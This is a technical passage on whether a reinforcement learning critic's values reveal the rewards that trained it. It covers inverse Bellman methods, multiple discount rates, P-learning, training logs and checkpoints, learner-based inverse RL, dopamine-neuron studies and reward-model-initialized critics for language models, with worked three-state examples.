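This test is less demanding than it may appear, because the researchers estimated the discount factors from responses to the same four known delays. A second task partly addresses that concern. On the same day, they had also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual track toward a reward. The discount factors from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, and the researchers could use those from the track to decode the odor delays, again except the shortest. The discount factor therefore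 seems to be at least partly a stable property of the neuron.

When the odor arrives, the TD error nearly equals the discounted value of what the odor predicts, because the mouse receives no water at that moment and its earlier expectations add little to the error.

In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) also examined reward size. They found that dopamine neurons in mice differ both in how they discount delays and in how they respond to different amounts. They used 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue to compute a map of the probability of each combination of amount and delay. The predicted reward times correlated with the animals' anticipatory behavior. Masset and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the discounting of single neurons and the discounting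 they inferred from licking. These findings are compatible, since a mouse could use the whole population to time its actions without following any one neuron's discount rate.

In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a related pattern across the striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine. Dopamine signals reflect the longest time horizons in the ventral part and the shortest in the dorsolateral part.

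An observer who sees only a blend of several critics may be unable to recover the true rewards with any single discount rate. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modeled an agent as a collection of small learners, each with its own exponential discount rate. Together they discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gradually later, as people and animals tend to do. Averaging the chain's critics at 0.9 and 0.5 gives values of 5.3, 7 and 10 for A, B and C. With a discount rate of 0.7, the inverse Bellman operator correctly assigns B a reward of 0, but it assigns A a reward of 5.3 − 0.7 × 7 = 0.4, even though A has no reward. No single discount rate gives a reward of 0 in both A and B.

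All these recordings concern when a reward will come and how large it will be. They don't show which state or event will provide it. In the odor experiment, the source was already known because the only reward was water from the experimenters.

### What behavior reveals at two discount rates

Changing the discount rate also helps observers who have no critic. Cao and colleagues showed that if an agent favors better actions without always choosing the best, its behavior is consistent with any assignment of values to states. They also proved that the behavior of two such agents with the same reward but different discount rates usually determines that reward up to a constant. Behavior in two different environments can do the same.

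Suppose an agent in A can move to B or end the episode, with no immediate reward for either. If C gives a reward of 10 and the entropy weight is 1, the logarithm of the odds of moving is 10γ². A patient agent, with a discount rate of γ = 0.9, moves about 3,300 times for every time it stops, while an impatient agent, with γ = 0.5, moves only about 12 times. If moving instead gave an immediate reward of 8.1 and nothing followed, the odds would be about 3,300 to 1 for both agents. The patient agent's behavior is the same in both cases, so we can detect the delay only by comparing it with the impatient agent's.

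For an environment with n states and k actions per state, the comparison gives nk equations in 2n unknowns, which are the two agents' values at each state. The equations must be different enough to rule out unwanted solutions. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if no unwanted solutions remain, which generally requires actions that affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The chain fails this requirement completely because it has only one action per state.

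Even when the requirement holds, the equations may be nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated behavior then become large errors in the reward. The critics at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 have the same problem. Cao and colleagues describe how to check for near-redundancy by comparing the largest singular value of the system with its second smallest.

The remaining constant doesn't affect predictions of behavior in their setting, where the task never ends, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice. It does matter for deciding whether a state is rewarding or just less punishing than the others. One accurate entry from a critic would determine the constant, since behavior already determines everything else.

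Planning horizons can play the same role as discount rates. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues about agents that act until a fixed deadline. At the last decision, only the immediate reward and the final payoff matter. If the observer knows the final payoff, they can infer from that decision how the immediate rewards for the actions in a state differ. They can then use earlier decisions to infer how the states compare. Behavior again determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same throughout, the agent can reach every state, and its possible action sequences lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

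Critics with different deadlines would reveal the rewards more directly. If one critic counts only the reward in the current state, another counts rewards over two steps and a third over three, their values for A are 0, 0 and 8.1. Subtracting neighboring values gives the discounted reward at each delay, and errors of up to 0.01 in the values cause errors of at most 0.02 in each difference. This method avoids the extrapolation that makes critics with high discount rates so sensitive to errors.

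### Reading the environment from critics with known rewards

Developers sometimes train one agent on many goals, with a separate value function for each. If they chose the goals, they know the rewards and can learn about the environment from the value functions.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, treats the simplest case, in which nothing is random and one set of values is available. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state:

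V(s') = [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)] / γ.

The observer then looks for the state with that value, which is how we identified B as the state after A in the chain.

The method still fails when two states have the same value, but it doesn't need exact values. It always finds the right state if every estimate is off by less than δ/(2/γ + 2), where δ is the smallest gap between two true values. The smallest gap in the chain is 0.9, so the method is guaranteed to work when all errors are below about 0.21. It can also work with larger errors. After ten episodes of training, A's value is still off by 0.44, yet 7.66/0.9 = 8.51 is closer to B's stored value of 8.90 than to any other. In a test on small environments, Adamczyk recovered every transition when the values were precise, and errors reduced accuracy less when the gaps were larger.

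If several states share the required value, Adamczyk suggests using more critics. Each critic gives a list of candidates for the next state, and the true next state must be on every list. For example, if A could lead to B or to another state with value 9, a critic trained on a reward that distinguishes the two would show which one follows A.

#### Random transitions

When transitions are random, the values give only an average over the next states, so looking up a single state no longer works. Letcher and colleagues solve this with linear algebra. Each critic with a known reward r_g gives one equation about the unknown probabilities:

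Σ P(s'|s,a) V_g(s') = [Q_g(s,a) − r_g(s)] / γ,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. They count rewards on arrival, which changes how the equation looks but not what it implies. Put the values for each goal into a row of a matrix W, the unknown probabilities into a column p and the right-hand sides into a column q. The equations become Wp = q. If the columns of W are linearly independent, only one p solves them.

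In the chain, take three goals that give a reward of 1 in A, in B and in C respectively, and 0 elsewhere, with a discount rate of 0.9:

| Goal | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Average value after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach C | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column is A's value minus its reward, divided by 0.9. The row for A shows that the agent never returns to A. The row for B then shows that it always moves to B, and the row for C confirms that it never goes straight to C. The critic with values 8.1, 9 and 10 was also consistent with a jump to C that carried a 10% risk of ending, which these three critics together rule out.

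For large environments, Letcher and colleagues propose an iterative method called P-learning. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment. P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. In its simplest form, the update is

p ← p − α Wᵀ(Wp − q),

where α is a small step size and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The term in brackets is the amount by which the current model misses the values, and each step reduces it.

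P-learning returns an answer even when the values don't determine one. Letcher and colleagues prove that it then settles on the solution closest to the initial guess. Suppose we use only the critic with values 8.1, 9 and 10, know that A's reward is 0 and start from the guess that A always leads to C. That guess gives an average next value of 10, but it should be 9. P-learning then settles on about 96% for C, −3% for A and −4% for B. These numbers fit the critic perfectly but aren't valid probabilities. A variant that keeps the probabilities valid still can't identify the right model among the valid ones. Running the method from several initial guesses would reveal the problem, because the answers would differ.

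A model can be the only one that fits an agent's action values and still be wrong. Letcher and colleagues prove that when there are as many goals as states, exactly one model fits almost any list of action values, including values from an agent that has barely begun to learn. That model describes the real environment only to the extent that the values are accurate.

#### How many goals does it take?

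If nothing in the environment is random, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions are rewards that produce ties, such as the common choice of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Adding a little noise to the rewards before training removes the ties.

With random transitions, the observer generally needs at least as many goals as there are states. If the observer knows that each action has at most N possible next states, and knows which ones, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. If the observer knows only the limit N, 2N − 1 are enough. For a robot that can slip to any of four known neighboring squares, three goals would be enough, however large the building.

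Recovery also requires that no goal's reward function be a weighted sum of the others. Even then, it can fail in rare cases when the agent follows a different policy for each goal. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which recovery fails at a discount rate of 1/√2, about 0.707, and works at every other rate.

Training critics at more discount rates can't replace training them on more goals. Suppose a state S leads to one of three final states, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The probabilities might be one third each, or 20%, 60% and 20%. The average reward is 5 in both cases, so S is worth 5γ at every discount rate γ. Letcher and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, in some environments, the action values for one reward don't determine the dynamics, even if they are known for every discount rate and policy.

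So although the critics with n + 1 discount rates determine the reward in every state, they don't determine how much each state contributes to the value of another. At a discount rate of 0.9, S is worth 4.5. Z contributes 3 of this if the probabilities are equal, and 1.8 if they are 20%, 60% and 20%.

#### Results with trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on three kinds of task. In FourRooms, a small maze, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly. They needed one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

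In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent learned to bring the fingertip to four positions. The theory for continuous environments with goals of this type requires goals that cover the whole space, so four should not have been enough. Yet the extracted dynamics had a normalized squared error of only 0.00012, even though the values themselves had an error of 0.57.

Neighboring values can be consistent with each other while all being wrong, as with the critics that had small Bellman errors. P-learning uses only this consistency, which is probably why it worked so well here, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

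The researchers then planned new behavior entirely inside the extracted model. The resulting policies were close to optimal for three goals outside the training set: a fingertip position twice as far away, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The speeds are the most striking case because no training reward had depended on speed. Across networks of different sizes, when agents performed better, their values also encoded the dynamics more accurately (rank correlation 0.98).

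In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The researchers took this as evidence that agents with different objectives can learn similar models. It also means that checking one extracted model against another can miss most of the error, because these two models shared almost all of theirs.

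Reacher and MountainCar are deterministic, and P-learning has not yet been tested in a very large environment with many discrete states. The method also needs action values, because a critic that stores only state values reveals at most the average transition under the policy, not what each action does.

### Using known rewards to find an unknown one

Finding the reward with the inverse Bellman operator requires knowing the dynamics, which P-learning can find only if the reward is already known. An observer who has only one critic and knows neither the reward nor the dynamics can't use either method.

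If an agent has critics for several goals that its developers chose, an observer can use them to help recover the unrecorded reward behind another set of values. The observer first works out the dynamics from those critics, then applies the inverse Bellman operator to the unexplained values, using the dynamics and the policy and discount rate behind those values. In the chain, the observer can work out from the three known goals that A leads to B, B leads to C, and the episode ends after C. The values 8.1, 9 and 10 then give rewards of 0, 0 and 10.

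A shorter method works if all the critics evaluate the same policy at the same discount rate. The value of a state for the goal "reach C" is then the expected discounted number of visits to C, which is an entry of the matrix M. The critics for the three goals are the columns of M, and solving V = Mr gives the unknown rewards. This method needs only state values, so we don't have to extract the dynamics. M also gives the contributions directly, so we can tell from the goal critics that 8.1 of A's value comes from C.

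Both routes require all the critics to come from the same environment, with the same states. If someone closed a path after the agent had learned the known goals, the calculation would combine old dynamics with new values. The observer must also know the exact rewards behind the known critics, including any clipping or bonus in the training code, and the known goals must be numerous and varied enough for the environment. On the longer route, the observer also needs to know the policy behind the unexplained values, its discount rate, and the action values for every action that policy might take. If only the discount rate is missing, the result is the line of rewards found earlier.

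Small errors in the extracted dynamics can cause large errors in the recovered reward when values are large compared with rewards. The agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount rate of 0.99, has a value of 100 in every state. If the extracted model wrongly includes a 1% chance that the episode ends, the recovered reward is 100 − 0.99 × 99 = 1.99, almost twice the true one. Letcher and colleagues tested how well extracted dynamics support planning, but didn't test whether they are accurate enough to recover an unknown reward.

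The procedure is most useful when the trained agent is available but the original environment is not. An observer who can still run the environment can measure its transitions directly and avoid most of these assumptions. Critics at several known discount rates avoid the circularity in another way. They determine the rewards without any known goal, but only if their values are accurate enough to extrapolate from.

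### Critics that predict a whole distribution

An ordinary critic estimates the average total discounted reward, while a distributional critic estimates the probability of each possible total. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that using distributional critics has brought large performance gains in machine learning.

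A distributional critic also separates two explanations that ordinary critics cannot distinguish. With the delayed prize, the discounted total from A is always 8.1. With a risk of ending and no discounting, the total is 10 in 81% of episodes and 0 in the other 19%. Both average 8.1, but their distributions are easy to tell apart. A distributional critic would also distinguish the two sets of probabilities for reaching X, Y and Z, which ordinary critics cannot do, however many discount rates they use.

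The extra information does not help distinguish the other explanations of the chain. The immediate rewards, the delayed prize, the mixture, the penalty for moving and the jump involve no chance, so the total from A is always 8.1 in all five. The inverse Bellman operator therefore still works, giving fixed rewards that exactly reproduce the whole distribution for any deterministic transitions and any discount rate below 1.

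The method of Sousa and colleagues learns amounts and delays together, so it would represent A's future as a reward of 10 in two steps. That rules out the immediate rewards, the mixture and the penalty for moving, but it doesn't identify which state provides the reward. If B led to D from the earlier example instead of C, A's future would be represented the same way, because D provides the same reward at the same delay.

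## What does the training history add?

Engineers often keep some record of how they trained a critic. The fullest record is a log of every move the agent made and every reward it received. Checkpoints, which are copies of the critic saved during training, contain no rewards, but we can sometimes calculate the rewards from how the values changed between checkpoints. The training code alone gives the learning rule, the starting values and usually the discount rate, so we can work out which sum the critic estimates but not which rewards went into it. With a discount rate of 0.9, the delayed prize, the jump and the endless circle with its reward of 2.71 would all train the same critic.

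### What a log settles

One logged episode of the chain has three entries: a reward of 0 in A and a move to B, a reward of 0 in B and a move to C, and a reward of 10 in C, where the episode ends. If rewards don't vary, these entries give the whole reward function for the three states without the Bellman equation. The log also helps with working out contributions, because counting the moves gives an estimate of P_π. The discount rate γ can then be found from the critic, since B's reward is 0 and its value of 9 must therefore be γ times C's value of 10.

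The counts should come from recent episodes. Suppose the agent in A could also stop, and did so half the time in the first half of training but never afterwards. Over the whole log it moved on 75% of the time, so using the whole log would put C's contribution to A's value at 6.1 instead of 8.1. A saved record may also lack rewards that the agent learned from early on, because many agents store their transitions in a replay buffer that discards the oldest ones when it is full.

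A log contains nothing about states the agent never entered, though a neural network assigns values to those too. The log's usefulness also depends on whether the engineers recorded the environment's own reward or the one the critic received after clipping and the addition of an exploration bonus. If the log lists the task reward and the bonus separately, multiplying each by M gives its contribution to the value, which can't be recovered from a critic trained on their sum.

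### Calculating rewards from checkpoints

A one-step TD update changes the value of s from V_old(s) to V_new(s), using the reward in s and the old value of the next state. Solving the update for the reward gives

r(s) = V_old(s) + [V_new(s) − V_old(s)]/α − γV_old(s').

The training run from the first section used a step size of one half. In its fourth episode, B's value rose from 4.5 to 6.1875, when C's value was 8.75. The formula gives 4.5 + 3.375 − 7.875 = 0, which is B's true reward. Applying the inverse Bellman operator to the unfinished critic after that episode would have given −2.25.

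Checkpoints can also reveal the discount rate and the step size. The update for B is

V_new(B) = (1 − α)V_old(B) + αr(B) + αγV_old(C),

and each episode supplies one such equation:

| Episode | Old V(B) | Old V(C) | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The first row gives αr(B) = 0, so B's reward is 0. The second gives αγ = 0.45. The third gives 1 − α = 0.5, so α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Only this discount rate fits the training history, although any rate from 0 to 1 fits the finished critic. To work this out, the observer has to know that B leads to C and that the algorithm was one-step TD learning with a constant step size.

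The path of the values during training also distinguishes discounting from a risk that the episode ends. If the episode sometimes ends at B, B's value drops each time that happens. With the delayed prize, values that start at zero only rise.

These calculations need a checkpoint before and after each update. Engineers usually save far fewer, and in a neural network a single update changes the values of many states. The formula also divides the change in value by the step size, which magnifies small errors. With a step size of 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the change puts the reward off by 1. Adding noise to the values can therefore make the rewards harder to recover. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) treats the rewards as sensitive data that an outsider could infer by querying a released value function, and proposes adding random noise to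 the function to prevent this.

### The order in which values appear

Even a few early checkpoints can tell rival explanations apart. Take one-step TD learning with a step size of 1, a zero start, and updates in the order in which the agent visits the states. Four of the explanations then produce these values for A, B and C:

| Explanation | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
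| Delayed prize | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 9, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| Immediate rewards | 8.1, 9, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| Mixture | 3.6, 4, 10 | 5.6, 9, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| Cost of moving | −0.9, −1, 10 | −1.9, 9, 10 | 8.1, 9, 10 |

With the delayed prize, the critic learns the value of C first, then B, then A. If each state gives a reward equal to its own value, the critic learns all three values at once. The two critics are identical from the third episode on, so someone who saved only later copies could not tell from them which rewards were used.

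The values after the first episode are the rewards. When the algorithm updates A, B's value is still 0, so A's new value is just A's reward, and the same goes for B and C. With a smaller step size, the values at the first checkpoint are the rewards multiplied by that step size.

All of this depends on the learning rule. With the delayed prize, a Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns, fills in all three values in the first episode, as if the rewards were immediate. Two-step returns fill in B and C in the first episode and A in the second. An observer who took this for one-step learning would conclude that B gives a reward of 9. One-step learning can mislead in the same way if the program updates C, B and A in that order after the episode ends, because each update can use the value just written.

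When the reward is known, the order of learning can be evidence about the learning rule. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, measured dopamine signals in mice that were learning that an odor predicted water. In every animal, the peak of the signal between odor and water moved earlier as learning progressed, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. Such a shift appeared in their simulated TD learner but not in their simulated Monte Carlo learner. The experimenters supplied the water, so they knew the source of the value and could use the timing to study the learning rule. A missing shift would have been weaker evidence, because some versions of TD learning don't produce one either.

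### Belief maps

The second table that Yau and colleagues keep during training, the belief map H, holds a list of expected discounted visits for each state and action. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the algorithm also updates the map:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s',a*) − H(s,a)].

Here 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest action value in s'. This is the Q-learning update with the reward replaced by a record of the visit.

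After four episodes of the chain with a step size of one half, A's list is 0.94 visits to A, 0.62 to B and 0.253 to C. Multiplying these by the rewards 0, 0 and 10 and adding the results gives 2.53, the value the critic stores for A at that point. The true discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The belief map therefore accounts for the critic's current values, including their errors.

The proof that the two tables always agree uses induction. Suppose that before an update, every list multiplied by the rewards gives the stored value. The new list for A is (1 − α) times its old list plus α times the sum of one visit to A and γ times B's list. Multiplying by the rewards turns this into

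(1 − α)V(A) + α[r(A) + γV(B)],

which is the critic's new value for A. If both tables start at zero, they agree at the start, so they agree after every update.

A neural network with random initial weights breaks the first step of the proof. If A's value starts at 5 and its list starts at zero, the two disagree by 5 before training begins. In a table that updates one fixed policy, this gap g changes by a rule of its own:

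g(s) ← (1 − α)g(s) + αγg(s').

The gap between the two tables changes as values do under TD learning without rewards, so it shrinks toward 0 in states that the agent keeps visiting and stays the same in states it never visits. Any remaining gap is the part of a value that no recorded visit to a reward can account for. This argument holds only roughly for networks, because they approximate both tables.

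For the main blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues trained an agent on 500,000 hands dealt from an endless supply of cards. The result of a hand depends on the dealer's cards, so the same decision can lead to different rewards. To give each outcome a fixed reward, they added four final states: going bust, and sticking followed by a win, a draw or a loss. When the player had 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for taking another card peaked at a total of 20, as expected, since so many cards count as 10. The agent planned to keep drawing until its total was high. They also confirmed that the map multiplied by the rewards matched the action values.

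Someone with a zero-start belief map and the critic can recover the rewards without a log, the transitions or the discount rate. After four episodes, C's list contains 0.9375 visits to C, and C's value is 9.375, so C's reward is 10. The lists for B and A then give rewards of 0. But a full map needs an entry for every pair of states, which is 100 million entries for 10,000 states, and more if it also distinguishes actions. For a pole-balancing task, the researchers had to divide the continuous range of positions and speeds into 162 cells.

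### Histories that omit the starting values

When a value table's training history is unknown, the effect of its starting values can look like the effect of a reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the ordinary reward plus potential-based shaping with a function Φ. The other receives only the ordinary reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its action values in each state s. If the two agents have the same experiences, their values change by the same amounts at every update.

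Suppose Φ is again 5 in B and 0 elsewhere. The shaped agent starts with a value of 0 in every state and receives rewards of 4.5, −5 and 10. The other agent starts with values of 0, 5 and 0 and receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With a step size of one half, the first episode changes both agents' values by 2.25, −2.5 and 5. By the end of training, both agents' values have changed by a total of 8.1, 4 and 10, but the shaped agent stores 4 for B and the other stores 9.

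The agents also behave alike. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values in a state, and adding Φ(s) to every action value doesn't change those differences. A history of every action and TD error, but no values, therefore can't distinguish the two agents. For any starting table, some shaped reward fits such a history. One saved copy of the critic is enough to tell the agents apart, because subtracting the recorded changes from it gives the starting values.

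The result covers Q-learning, Sarsa and other TD methods that store values in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the result's conditions as unrealistically strict, since two separately trained agents won't have the same experiences. But such agents choose actions with the same probabilities whenever their experiences have matched so far, so the two kinds of agent would not differ systematically over many runs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that whether an agent could exploit the shaping on a 25-by-25 grid depended on its initial action values, which the equivalence also explains.

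### Inferring rewards from an agent that is still learning

An outsider may have no values at all, only a view of the agent's behavior as it improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent derives each new policy π₂ from the soft action values of its previous policy π₁, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The logarithm of the new policy then gives the old action values, apart from an unknown number for each state. Applying the inverse soft Bellman operator produces

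r̄(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ, in the state that follows.

The recovered reward r̄ is provably the true reward up to potential shaping, the same ambiguity that remains after watching an expert. Watching more of the learning doesn't reduce this ambiguity, because shaping leaves every step of improvement unchanged. However, the observer doesn't have to wait for the agent to become good. If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the reward can be recovered up to a constant.

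In a small grid world, the researchers gave the observer two exact policies, a random one that scored −19.7 and one from a single improvement later that scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. In a harder test, the observer saw only samples of behavior and assumed the wrong entropy weight. The observer still beat agents that used two other learning rules, but it scored 3.65, below a Q-learning agent's average of 3.99. Good scores show that a recovered reward leads to good behavior, but a shaped reward would too.

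Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the agent adjusts its policy's parameters in the direction that increases its expected return fastest. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Each observed step then gives linear equations for the weights, with a unique least-squares solution if the matrix of equations has full rank.

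Suppose the agent in A can move to B or stop, and moves with probability p. If its one parameter is the log-odds of moving, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the value of moving. At p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.2025, so an observer can calculate that moving is worth 8.1. But the rewards in B and C affect the step only through the sum 0.9r(B) + 0.81r(C). Every later step gives the same equation multiplied by a different number, so the matrix never has full rank, and the observer can't tell which state gives the reward. Shaping causes the same problem in general, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount and so doesn't affect the gradient.

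The learning rate matters because doubling the reward and halving the rate produces the same steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the rate. Ramponi and colleagues also offer a version that estimates it, but without other information about scale, this version can recover only the relative sizes of the weights. Once the agent's policy is optimal, the gradient is zero, so further observation adds no evidence.

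An observer who assumes less about the learner can infer less about its rewards. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the agent's average loss from wrong choices approaches zero over time. They prove that an observer can then learn which action is best but can't in general learn the rewards. For example, an agent that soon settles on a machine paying 1 may behave the same way whether the other machine pays 0.9 or nothing. If the agent keeps choosing worse options at a rate that depends on their estimated value, and those estimates converge to the true values, the observer can infer the differences in reward from how often the agent chooses each option. To infer the rewards themselves, the observer also needs another fact, such as their sum.

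### Which experiences influenced the agent?

A full log also lets researchers ask which experiences mattered most. Data attribution methods estimate how a trained system would differ without a particular training record. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, apply this approach to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. They score each record in the latest batch by how far its update pushed the policy toward a chosen action or a higher return. The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign.

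Influence in this sense differs from being a reward source. In the chain with a step size of 1, if we delete the first visit to C, the critic learns everything one episode later and ends up with the same values. That record therefore has no influence on the final critic, even though C's reward accounts for all of A's value. If training stops after three episodes and we delete the third visit to A, A's value is 0 instead of 8.1, so that record has a large influence even though its reward is 0.

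Influence is also hard to measure because an agent that learned something different would have collected different data later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying the old log without one record can't in general reveal that record's full effect, and constructs a case in which the replay gets the direction of the effect wrong. Logged data is enough in some simpler problems, where the agent affects later data only through known action probabilities and the log covers the alternatives.

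In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a record's influence through later rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful in the short run turned out to be beneficial. Including the effect on later data barely improved their estimates, which had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of actual retraining either way. This is somewhat at odds with Rege's result, but the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, so later data had little time to diverge.

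### Values left over from an old reward

Rewards in the training history can differ from present rewards. If C stops giving a reward after training and the agent never returns there, the inverse operator still recovers the old reward of 10.

If the agent does return, the result can match neither the old reward nor the new one. With one-step learning and a step size of 1, the values and recovered rewards are:

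| Episodes since the change | Values of A, B, C | Recovered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 1 | 8.1, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |
| 2 | 8.1, 0, 0 | 8.1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

After one episode, B appears to give a reward of 9, and after two, A appears to give a reward of 8.1, though neither has ever given any reward. Either a training log or a checkpoint from before the change would immediately reveal the mistake.

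In a large environment, values left over from earlier rewards can last much longer. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a test with two end states at opposite sides of the environment, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. After training, the experimenters reduce the 4 to 1 and confine the agent to the area near that end state with a one-way passage, so it learns about the change without revisiting the rest of the environment. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) explains that to adapt, the agent has to apply the new information to states it hasn't visited recently, an ability usually associated with agents that plan using a model.

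An ordinary TD critic that stores its values in a table would then contain values from two periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state just outside the passage, two steps from the altered end state, would keep its old value of 3.24, while the value of the next state would fall from 3.6 to 0.9. The inverse operator would give the outer state a reward of 3.24 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, solely because it combines an old value with a new one.

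### Copied critics

If someone copies the values 8.1, 9 and 10 into a new agent that gets no reward at C, the new agent's log contains no reward that could explain them. The rewards of 10 that produced them are in the original agent's log. If the values were instead left over from the agent's own earlier training, the early entries in its log would contain those rewards. A checkpoint saved before the new agent's first episode would show that it started with the copied values.

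Developers of language models often start a critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this can go badly wrong when models write long chains of reasoning. The reward model never learned to judge unfinished answers and tends to give shorter fragments lower scores. Suppose it scores a prompt at 2, the text after one token at 5 and the text after two at 10, and every answer earns 10 at the end. A correct critic would store 10 throughout. With no discounting, applying the inverse operator to the copied scores gives rewards of −3, −5 and 10, but the two penalties don't exist.

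The same scores distort training. The first token seems to lead to 8 more than expected and the second to 5 more, so early tokens get too much credit. In the experiments, the model's answers became shorter and worse. To correct this, the researchers trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before the main training began. Together with a change to how the critic learned during training, this raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same initial training. Learning from complete returns makes it harder to trace values back to rewards, because the order in which the values appear no longer shows how far away the reward was.

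A critic's starting point doesn't always matter. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that critics initialized from a reward model and critics initialized from an ordinary fine-tuned language model converged to similar results. Whether the starting point matters may depend on the length of the answers, because small errors at each token add up over a long text.

Some critics never learn from the current agent's experience. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model on human preference data, freezes it, and uses it as the critic for training policies. A complete log of a policy's training would not explain the critic's values, since nothing the policy did affected them. Tracing them requires the preference data and the value model's own training history.

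## Does looking inside the network settle the matter?

An engineer can read every weight in a neural network and record the output of every unit. This can show how the network now computes a value, but it does not reveal which reward led training to produce that computation, because different rewards can lead to the same computation.

### Two networks with the same values

Two critics for the three-state chain could both return 8.1, 9 and 10. The first computes d, the number of steps to C, and returns 10 × 0.9^d. The second has one unit per state and stores a separate number for each.

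The first network uses the distance d to C, which would matter if C held the reward. Distance would also matter if a designer had rewarded the agent directly for being near C, with an immediate reward of 10 × 0.9^d in each state and a discount rate of 0. The network's factor of 0.9 could reflect either discounting or a 10% risk that the episode ends at each step. The second network is a table whose numbers could be immediate rewards, but TD learning would fill it with the same numbers if only C gave a reward.

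The network's internals can still make one explanation more likely. Suppose an engineer trains many critics on each kind of reward, and 90% of those trained on the delayed prize compute distance, compared with 30% of those trained on immediate rewards. Finding a distance computation in the original critic then triples the odds that it was trained on the delayed prize. If the two explanations were equally likely before, the probability that it was trained on the delayed prize is now 75%.

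Inspecting the network can't prove which rewards trained it, because training under any of the rival explanations could end with the same weights. If we continue training the finished distance network with rewards of 8.1, 9 and 10 and a discount rate of 0, every TD error is 0, so no weight changes. The errors are also all 0 under the mixture, the cost of moving and the jump. Under the risk of ending, they average 0.

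### Critics with a separate output for each reward

Designers can avoid part of the problem by building a critic that keeps different rewards separate. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) divided an agent into subagents, each with its own reward and action values. The agent adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

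*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a single neural network with several outputs, called heads. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. The network had one head per location and a final layer that added the heads' outputs. The researchers trained this network in two ways. In the hybrid version, each head learned from the reward at its own location. In the other version, the network learned only from the total reward, using the standard DQN algorithm. The hybrid version learned clearly better, even though the network was the same.

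The difference between the two versions is even larger for tracing values. A head that learns from its own reward has its own Bellman equation, which has only one solution for a given policy. When training fits only the total, any amount can move from one head to another without affecting the fit.

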